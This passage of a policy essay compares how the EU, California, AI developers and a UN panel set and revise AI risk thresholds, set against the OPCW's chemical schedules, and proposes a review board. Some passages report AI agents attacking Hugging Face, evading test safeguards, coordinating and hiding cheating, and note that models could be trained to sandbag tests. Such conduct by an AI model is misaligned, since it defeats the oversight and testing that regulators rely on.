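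The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a measure made under powers the EU's legislators have given it. *Chapter XI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu grants these powers for five years from 1 August 2024 and extends them automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects. Under *Article 97*, the Commission must first consult experts from each member state, and either institution may revoke the powers at any time. A delegated act takes effect if neither institution objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Council needs a qualified majority to object, so a single government cannot hold up a change as Russia and Burundi did with the chemical schedules.

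Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It sets no review interval and leaves open whether the thresholds should rise or fall. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so an official worried about a particular dangerous ability would want to lower the threshold. But the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the aim as singling out the most advanced models, which would mean raising the threshold as training runs grow. At least part of the question is therefore political, since two officials could agree on every technical trend and still propose opposite changes.

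In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, the Commission had still not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

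This delay makes enforcement harder. The Commission gained the power to demand access to models on 2 August 2026, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If the threshold catches dozens of models, the unit has to spread its attention over many that no longer stand out. The Board had a similar worry about longer schedules in 2008.

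### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which is the closest existing counterpart to the OPCW's Board. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The panel may have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission chooses them from people who answer a public call, whereas governments put forward the candidates for the Board. The Commission should appoint one to three members from each EU country and from each of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, as long as suitable people apply. At least four fifths of the members must come from these countries.

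Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The OPCW's AI group was less strict and included a member from Google DeepMind. The rule makes sense for a panel that advises on enforcement against providers, although it excludes many of the people who know the newest models best. The Commission also pays members for work that the AI Office requests, whereas the states that founded the Board agreed to cover only travel and daily expenses.

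The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". Members can issue one if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions in Article 51, even if its developer used less compute than the threshold. An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 votes on a full panel. Once the AI Office considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or require measures. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

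Unlike the OPCW's Board, the panel can force a response, because the AI Office must either act on an alert or close it. But an alert concerns a particular model, so the panel can only advise on the 10^25 threshold itself. The regulation also does not require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert, though it does require reasons for refusing the panel's request for company data.

To obtain that data, a member leading one of the panel's tasks needs the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office may still refuse if it thinks the request is unnecessary, disproportionate or a risk to trade secrets. If it agrees, the Commission sends a formal request to the company, and only the lead member and the contributors to the task see the answer. This gives the EU panel a stronger route to evidence than the OPCW's Board, which can only ask governments for data.

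The regulation dates from March 2025, but the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members only on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, and on 9 October they held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Members then contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November the panel discussed the scope of its first work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among other subjects, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which mentions no alert.

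The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that gives incorrect or misleading information can be fined, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. Still, much of the system depends on what companies report about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from three civil-society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell. The groups want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about their compute use and test results. Such checks are basic to a compute threshold because developers count their own compute.

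### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its compute threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and includes compute used for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

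Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 sets dates for reviewing its definitions. Under section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department only advises, so the legislature would have to pass a bill to change the definitions, and it does not have to respond to the recommendations. Still, the department has to consider updates every year, which nobody has to do for the chemical schedules.

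The department has to consider scientific literature, thresholds in federal and international rules, and the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies. It must also consider how early a developer could know that the law applies, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders could verify that the law applies. These last three considerations favour a compute threshold. A developer cannot know before training whether a model will pass a capability test, and outsiders would struggle to check the result. The department is therefore more likely to recommend changing the compute number than adopting another kind of threshold.

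Section 22757.14 gives the department no power to demand data from developers. The state's Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised yearly information on safety incidents in 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025), which is too late to inform the first recommendations.

SB 53 leaves capability thresholds to the companies. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which includes expert-level help with a chemical weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It can lawfully loosen its own thresholds, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

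New York finished revising its RAISE Act in 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. Shared thresholds are simpler for developers but may be harder to change, because the two laws would no longer match if one state updated its definitions alone.

### Developers' chemical and biological levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both link safeguards to levels of dangerous ability. The table paraphrases their chemical and biological levels, using version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's levels may change again, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

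| Developer | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model can significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to obtain and use weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes |
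| OpenAI | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole production cycle for a biological threat without human involvement |

The companies define their levels similarly. The lower level concerns known weapons and unskilled people, and the upper level concerns new weapons and skilled people. Like the guidelines for the chemical schedules, the definitions contain no numbers and leave assessors room to disagree, in this case over words such as "significantly" and "meaningful".

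OpenAI's use of 2021 as a fixed baseline is helpful. If the company instead compared each model with whatever was on the market, a new model would look less dangerous every time competitors released better ones. However, testers will find it harder each year to recreate the conditions of 2021.

Both companies have treated a model as having reached the lower level without proof that it had. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, and OpenAI took the same approach with its ChatGPT agent two months later. In 2012, by contrast, the Board treated a lack of peer-reviewed evidence on the Novichok agents as a reason to wait. A company can act on doubt more easily than 193 governments amending a treaty, because it can later relax its own safeguards.

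Deciding whether a model has reached the upper level depends heavily on judgement. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card describing the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for new weapons. Both statements can be true, because the threshold also concerns how destructive the resulting weapon would be. But outsiders cannot easily check this conclusion, which Anthropic reached about a model it sells.

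People inside or close to the AI companies set and update the thresholds. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board of directors oversees them. OpenAI's framework calls for a review at least once a year. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and appoints some of its directors.

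The companies have used this freedom. In April 2025 OpenAI cut its four risk levels to two, dropped persuasion as a category and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research. Anthropic's earlier policies also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, but the levels in version 3.0 cover only chemical and biological ones. According to Semafor, Anthropic also gave up its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That matters at least as much as a change in the levels, because a company can weaken a threshold by changing what happens when it is crossed, even if the definition stays the same.

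### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and confirmed its 40 members in February 2026. The Standard reports that the members come from every region and serve three-year terms, independent of any government, institution or company. Bengio, who also sits on the EU's panel, is one of its two co-chairs.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The *Preliminary Report* warned that AI capabilities are growing faster than safeguards, and that governments may lose their chance to act if they wait for clear evidence. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and the panel also writes short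 briefs on urgent subjects. A yearly cycle suits AI better than the OPCW's five-year one.

The panel issued the first of these in September 2026, about the attack on Hugging Face. According to the news agency dpa-AFX, it found that AI agents had got round the safeguards in their tests, coordinated with one another and hidden attempts to cheat. The panel concluded that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". On the same day, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must remain under human direction.

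Guterres welcomed the brief and the declaration. He also noted a call for governments to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". No such institution exists, and governments have not agreed on any thresholds that would trigger a meeting. The panel assesses existing research. It does not set thresholds, and it cannot require developers to hand over test results or governments to respond. In its first report, the panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, so many governments at such a meeting would depend on assessments made by others.

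### How the arrangements compare

The table describes the position in late November 2026.

| Threshold or body | Who advises | Who decides | How often | Evidence they may demand | Has a threshold changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Scientific panel; member states' experts | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | "When necessary"; no fixed interval | Documents and information from developers; the Commission may also evaluate models | No, as of the text of 27 July 2026 |
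| California's SB 53 | Department of Technology | The legislature | Yearly recommendations from 1 January 2027 | None from developers under the review section | No; first recommendations not yet due |
| Anthropic's policy | Company staff; Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board of directors | At least yearly under SB 53 | The company's own tests and records | Yes, in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's framework | Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders, with oversight by a board committee | At least yearly | The company's own tests and records | Yes, in April 2025 |
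| UN panel | The panel's 40 members | Nobody; it sets no thresholds | Yearly reports and occasional briefs | None | Not applicable |

Only the companies have changed their thresholds so far. This is partly because the government thresholds are recent. The EU's dates from 2023 and California's from 2025, while the chemical schedules went unchanged for 22 years. But unlike governments, the companies also hold the test results and can change their thresholds without anyone else's agreement.

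Those advantages come with a conflict of interest, because a stricter threshold can delay a company's own products. The Commission has less at stake commercially and can demand much of the same evidence, so it is the public body best placed to keep a threshold current. It has been slow to revise the 10^25 threshold even though the procedure is not hard, since a delegated act needs neither a treaty conference nor a consensus. As with the Novichok agents, most of the delay has come before any formal proposal.

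## Running an AI threshold review on the Board's pattern

A body that keeps AI thresholds current could borrow much from the OPCW, including its independent board, its temporary expert groups and the deadlines in its amendment procedure. It would also need the right to have its advice answered, which the Board lacks. Researchers and heads of AI companies have gone further, proposing international arrangements for AI that resemble arms control. The debate over those proposals bears on which parts of the OPCW are worth copying.

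### Proposals modelled on arms control

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five security arrangements: the IAEA, the OPCW, the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Its main conclusion is that an agreement needs a way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and outsiders learned from defectors that the Soviet Union had run a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff. The paper also suggests giving leading AI countries permanent seats or extra votes. The IAEA reserves 13 of its board's 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology.

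*Governing dual-use technologies* also covers keeping rules up to date. An AI institution would need permanent technical staff to interpret model tests, judge developers' safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and anticipate advances. Wasil and colleagues think a body that only polices might struggle to recruit such people.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists common objections to an "IAEA for AI". The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, private companies play a large role in AI, and governments do not agree on the risks of AI the way they agreed on the risks of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

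Enforcement is a real problem, as Iran's secret nuclear work shows. An Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002, and inspections confirmed it only afterwards. But this objection matters less for a threshold board, which would mostly deal with companies that operate openly under a regulator's law. The OPCW's industry inspections also partly address the point about private companies, because they already cover private firms through declarations that governments collect.

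The lack of agreement is harder to get around. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common standards for testing models, international reporting of serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted governments to build their own expertise. China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation. A day earlier President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). An AI organisation on the OPCW's scale is therefore unlikely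 to be set up soon, and even the IAEA opened only in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima.

Some researchers expect a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead, and others would combine functions from several institutional models, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. The UN's new AI panel already does similar work. A threshold board is small enough to start inside a single regulator, such as the European Commission, without waiting for a treaty. Common testing standards would still help, because two regulators using different tests could place the same AI model on opposite sides of the same threshold.

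### The trial in Trieste

The closest thing to a trial run was for the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members agreed in 2022 to work towards a scientific advisory mechanism. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 national academies, and the US National Academies tested the "hybrid" design that governments were discussing, using AI in the life sciences as the topic. In this design, an open body of experts from any member state narrows down a question, and a small body then studies it in depth.

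More than 75 experts from 40 countries joined the open stage, which the InterAcademy Partnership held online on 14 November 2023. For the second stage, 38 participants from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024, with 20 observers online. A science adviser drafted the report overnight and the group revised it. InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) estimates that an established board would need about a month for the same work. The organisers put scientific credentials before nationality, and participants wore personal name tags so that nobody appeared to speak for a country.

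The participants saw AI-assisted protein design as immediately relevant to the treaty, because tools for designing drugs might also help someone design toxins. They thought a temporary working group could study it further, and wanted continuous review of AI, perhaps as a standing agenda item. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*, they also pointed out that turning the digital outputs of AI tools into biological material takes laboratories, equipment and skilled people.

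Part of the participants' assessment was soon out of date. They listed as a limitation that current models could not use reason to develop research questions and hypotheses. Less than seven months later, in September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows Epoch's index of model capabilities rising by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature. The participants had warned that some limits might ease, but a regulator who relied on their list a year later would have been badly informed.

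The organisers called the trial "compelling evidence" that such a mechanism is feasible and useful. It showed that a diverse group can produce an agreed report in two days, but it mostly tested things the OPCW's Board already does well. The organisers picked the participants, judged their own trial and did not try to make recommendations, so nobody had to accept an unwelcome conclusion. The trial also did not require companies to hand over data or governments to reply.

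Governments were still designing the real mechanism in August 2026, almost four years after agreeing to develop one. Speakers at a discussion that month, run by the UN's disarmament research institute and the treaty's support unit, agreed that the mechanism should remain strictly advisory (UNIDIR 2026). An international AI board that started from nothing could easily take as long to design.

### Why a model is harder to list than a molecule

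Sarin's molecular structure is the same everywhere and does not change, so good reference data on it stay valid. Governments have argued over salts and variants of ricin, but a schedule entry usually settles what the rule covers.

An AI model does not have a fixed identity as a chemical does. Its developer may update it without renaming it, and customers may train it further on their own data or connect it to other software. Each change can affect what the model can do, so a test result describes one version in one set-up. A regulator could not keep a useful list of dangerous models as the Convention does for chemicals. A threshold therefore has to describe an ability or a quantity, and somebody has to test each important version against it.

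Access also differs. Any competent laboratory with a sample can analyse a chemical, but outsiders can test many of the most capable AI models only as far as the developer allows, because those models run only on computers the developer controls. If the developer leaves its safety filters on, testers who get a refusal learn about the filters but little about the model underneath. Once a developer releases a model for download, anyone can test it, but nobody can recall the copies.

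The chemical schedules become outdated when they omit a new agent, whereas a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated when it covers too many models as training runs grow.

### How far a threshold falls behind

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of the most advanced language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At this rate compute grows by a factor of 5^(m/12) over m months. The middle column of the table shows a much slower rate of compute growth. The last column assumes a dangerous capability that doubles every four months, and so grows by a factor of 2^(m/4).

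| Period | Compute growing 5× a year | Compute growing 2.5× a year | Capability doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 14 months, from the start of the OPCW's AI group to its report | 6.5 | 2.9 | 11 |
| 23 months, from the Board's July 2018 advice to the new schedule entries taking effect | 22 | 5.8 | 54 |
| 5 years, between Review Conferences | 3,125 | 98 | about 33,000 |

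Suppose a regulator wants to cover only the largest models and sets its threshold at the compute of the biggest training run on the day a working group starts. When the group reports 14 months later, the biggest run uses 6.5 times as much compute, so the threshold also covers many smaller models. The largest runs already exceed the thresholds in force. In an undated summary, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 50 times the EU's threshold and five times California's, and newer models may have used more.

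Growth affects a capability threshold differently. If the threshold describes a fixed level of danger, such as serious help for a novice who wants to make a known weapon, growth shortens the warning time but leaves the definition correct. If the best models have a tenth of the dangerous ability when a review begins, and that ability doubles every four months, they reach the threshold in just over 13 months, slightly before a group that takes 14 months would report. At the same rate, a board on a five-year cycle could find models at a thousandth of the dangerous level in one review and at 33 times the dangerous level in the next.

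The right interval between reviews depends on how much change the regulator can tolerate. If compute grows fivefold a year, a compute threshold is out of date by a factor of two after about five months. The regulator should therefore decide on the compute threshold at least once a year, and staff should update the measurements every few months in between. The assumed capability changes eightfold in a year, so the regulator also needs some power to act between reviews.

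Indexing the compute threshold to the largest known training runs would avoid constant decisions about updating it. This suits a rule meant to single out the most advanced developers. It would be a mistake for a rule about a fixed danger, because a model that was dangerous last year does not become safe when a competitor trains a bigger one. A better approach is for regulators to use compute to determine which developers have to test their models, since developers know in advance how much they will use, and to base the required safeguards on the test results.

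The extrapolation is weakest over five years. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of four- to sixfold growth a year, which compounds to a factor of between 5 and 8 over 14 months, but between about 1,000 and nearly 7,800 over five years. Growth may also slow, because training runs cannot outpace the supply of chips forever. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023. The table's middle column shows what would happen if training runs also grew by only 2.5 times a year.

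Part of the past growth came from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year. According to Epoch AI, runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and developers will probably reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this growth, the yearly rate would fall to roughly 3.6 times, or nearly 600-fold over five years. Developers could compensate by using more chips or several data centres at once.

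The capability column is even less certain, because the four-month doubling is only an assumption and some measures do not double at all. Epoch AI's index rises by a steady 14 points a year, or 70 points in five years. A doubled test score also may not mean doubled danger, because an attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill. The case for fast reviews holds without the five-year figures, because even at the slowest rate in the table, compute grows almost sixfold during a 23-month delay.

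### Writing a general duty first

Before they choose any threshold, lawmakers should write a duty that applies to every model. For example, they could forbid developers from offering a model that gives serious help towards a chemical or biological weapon unless the users have a lawful purpose and the safeguards match the danger. The OPCW's record strongly supports this, because the general purpose criterion covered Novichok agents, chlorine and epibatidine when the schedules did not.

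The general purpose criterion needs some changes to work for AI. It depends on what the holder of a chemical intends, but the developer of a general AI model usually intends no harm, and the same model may help both a pharmacist and a poisoner. An AI rule would have to depend on what the developer knew, or should have found out, about the model's abilities and on whether its controls were adequate. The Convention also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to fit its permitted purpose, and the rough counterpart for AI is who gets access to the model. A company can more easily justify giving an unfiltered model to a defence laboratory than offering it to the public.

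Companies would still need thresholds, because a general duty does not tell them when to test or report. A firm could also claim it did not know what its model could do. Like the general purpose criterion, an AI duty would need a regulator with the power to investigate.

### Appointing the board

A single regulator does not need governments to nominate members and can invite applications publicly, as the European Commission did for its scientific panel. The Trieste organisers looked at credentials first, then balanced region, gender and career stage. They concluded that the board would need social scientists as well as life scientists. A board reviewing AI thresholds would also need people who build tests and specialists in each danger the thresholds cover.

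The hardest membership question is what role to give company employees. A reasonable compromise between the OPCW group's practice and the EU panel's is to keep them off the standing board but let them give evidence to working groups and check drafts for technical errors. They should have no vote on a threshold that affects their employer.

The board should publish its disagreements. At the August 2026 discussion, speakers with experience of advisory bodies said that a transparent record of dissent can be more useful than a forced consensus. AI experts differ widely about what tests prove, so a regulator would learn more from a range of estimates with reasons than from a statement everybody could sign. Speakers also stressed that advice has an effect only after someone translates it for diplomats, and they recommended short briefs and informal meetings.

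One funded meeting a year, as at the OPCW, would be far too little for an AI threshold review. The board would need permanent staff and paid time for its members. The International Science Council (2025) argued that a scientific mechanism for the biological treaty should provide timely insights to all member states, whatever their resources, and the need is at least as great for AI.

The founders of an AI threshold review do not need to get every rule right at the start. The Trench notes that the OPCW's Board decided at its first session in 1998 to review its own terms of reference, and that the Conference amended them in 2004.

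### Working groups with one question

Under its terms of reference, the OPCW's AI group had to consider what people could now do that was not possible before. That question suits a survey, but a threshold review needs a narrower one, such as whether the current tests still separate models that can help a novice make a weapon from those that cannot. With a single question and weekly online meetings, a group of about 15 people could report in 90 days. If drafting takes a month, as the Trieste organisers estimated, that leaves two months to collect evidence.

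Political rivalry need not prevent this kind of work. The European Union and the United States paid for the OPCW group's activities, and China hosted one of its three full meetings. In *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons*, Kiyaei and Roul (2025) asked that civil-society organisations also take part in the OPCW's AI working group and receive funding for such work. Outside groups with no product to sell would be useful critics of developers' evidence, if they accept the same confidentiality rules as everyone else.

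Each report should list what would make its conclusions out of date, such as a particular test score or a fall in the cost of a technique. The OPCW's groups on convergence and AI both left this out. The board should then pass the report to the regulator unchanged, along with its own comments, as the OPCW's rules require.

### Starting a review

An AI board should be able to send the regulator a specific proposal, much as the World Health Organization does under the drug treaties. The OPCW's Board has to wait for a government to make one.

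A review should start when the regulator or a third of the board's members request it, or automatically after events such as a model passing an agreed test, a serious incident, or a reported training run five times the compute threshold. At current growth, a threshold set at the size of the largest run to date would trigger a review after about a year. Automatic triggers matter because nobody then has to take the political risk of calling for a review.

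Rival companies or governments might try to use requests against one another. The chair and two members could screen each request within two weeks and publish their reasons for any rejection.

### Getting the test data

An AI board that relied on open sources, as the OPCW's Board does, would be worse off, because a few companies hold almost all the evidence. Amodei told the Security Council that states should be able to assess the abilities of frontier models and verify one another's commitments, according to Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'*. His support is welcome, but it requires little of his company until a law specifies who may see what.

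The board needs the developer's own results, including the tests in which the model did poorly, and a description of how the developer ran them. Its testers also need to try the model with the safety filters off. They can record which version they examined with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. This gives the model a little of the fixed identity that molecules have, although the fingerprint does not cover the software around the model.

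Companies will object that their secrets may leak. Wasil and colleagues write that the United States rejected a verification protocol for the biological weapons treaty in 2001 partly out of concern for proprietary information, and they expect countries to accept more intrusion when they see more danger. To protect those secrets, the law could limit raw data to a small vetted team, give the full board a summary and publish only the conclusion. The test questions also need protection, because detailed questions about weapons could help an attacker, and a developer who had seen them could train its model to do well or badly on purpose.

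If a company refuses access, the regulator should treat its model as above the threshold until evidence shows otherwise, because the company could gain by withholding evidence if the regulator didn't. If a developer plans to release a model for download, the testing has to happen before the release.

### Deadlines and defaults

Deadlines have worked well at the OPCW when they existed. A fixed date ended the deadlock over the Board's terms of reference, but nobody had to answer the Board's 2018 suggestion to consider reviewing the schedules. An AI regulator should have 90 days from the advisory board's report to adopt the advice, amend it or reject it with published reasons.

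The law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline or its members cannot agree. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so a single objection keeps the old control lists in force. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has used the consensus rule to impede updates since it invaded Ukraine, and that other members have adopted controls outside the arrangement. The OPCW's two-thirds rule prevents such a veto, at least in principle.

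For AI, the default should depend on whether the board recommends stricter or looser rules. If the board finds that a model needs stricter safeguards, they would take effect provisionally and lapse after six months unless the regulator confirmed them. If the board advises looser rules, the existing ones would stay until the regulator acted. The defaults differ because a company can recover from a delayed release, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

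The table follows one review through these steps.

| Step | Time allowed | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| Members screen the request | 14 days | 14 |
| A working group reports | 90 days | 104 |
| The board adds its comments, and any provisional safeguards begin | 14 days | 118 |
| The regulator decides | 90 days | 208 |

At the current growth rate, compute would increase by a factor of 1.7 by day 118 and 2.5 by day 208. The assumed capability would roughly double by day 118 and increase by a factor of 3.3 by day 208. Interim powers therefore save about three months, which matters most when a model is already close to the threshold.

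The main objection is that unelected scientists would be making law. The speakers who wanted the biological treaty's mechanism to remain strictly advisory would probably raise it, and many governments would agree. Lawmakers could partly answer it by limiting the board to findings of fact, such as whether a model passed an agreed test, and writing the consequences into the law themselves. The regulator could cancel the safeguards at any time by its ordinary voting rule. Opponents might wait for the six months to run out, so the board would need the right to renew its finding once if new evidence supported it.

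Interim powers would also put the board under more pressure, because companies would lobby its members and governments would care much more about who was appointed. The OPCW's Board faces less of this pressure because its advice has no automatic effect. The stricter conflict-of-interest rules for standing members and the published dissents would matter more if a finding could delay a product worth billions.

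### Rechecking on a schedule

Every threshold should come up for review at least once a year, even if nobody has requested it. The existing threshold should stay in force until the regulator replaces it, because if thresholds expired on the review date, companies that wanted no rule would benefit from delay. The regulator should have to explain any decision to leave a threshold unchanged.

Between these reviews, staff should check every three months whether the tests still work. A test that nearly every new model passes can no longer show which ones are more dangerous, and it needs replacing even if the threshold's definition is sound. Staff should also count how many models each compute threshold covers. Public data will not be enough. Epoch AI's projections include only notable models that developers have announced, and it warns that the true number could easily be four times higher for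 thresholds well below the frontier.

A wider survey every few years would still be useful for questions a yearly check tends to miss, such as whether a new kind of danger needs its own threshold. The yearly review should also consider removing thresholds that no longer serve a purpose.
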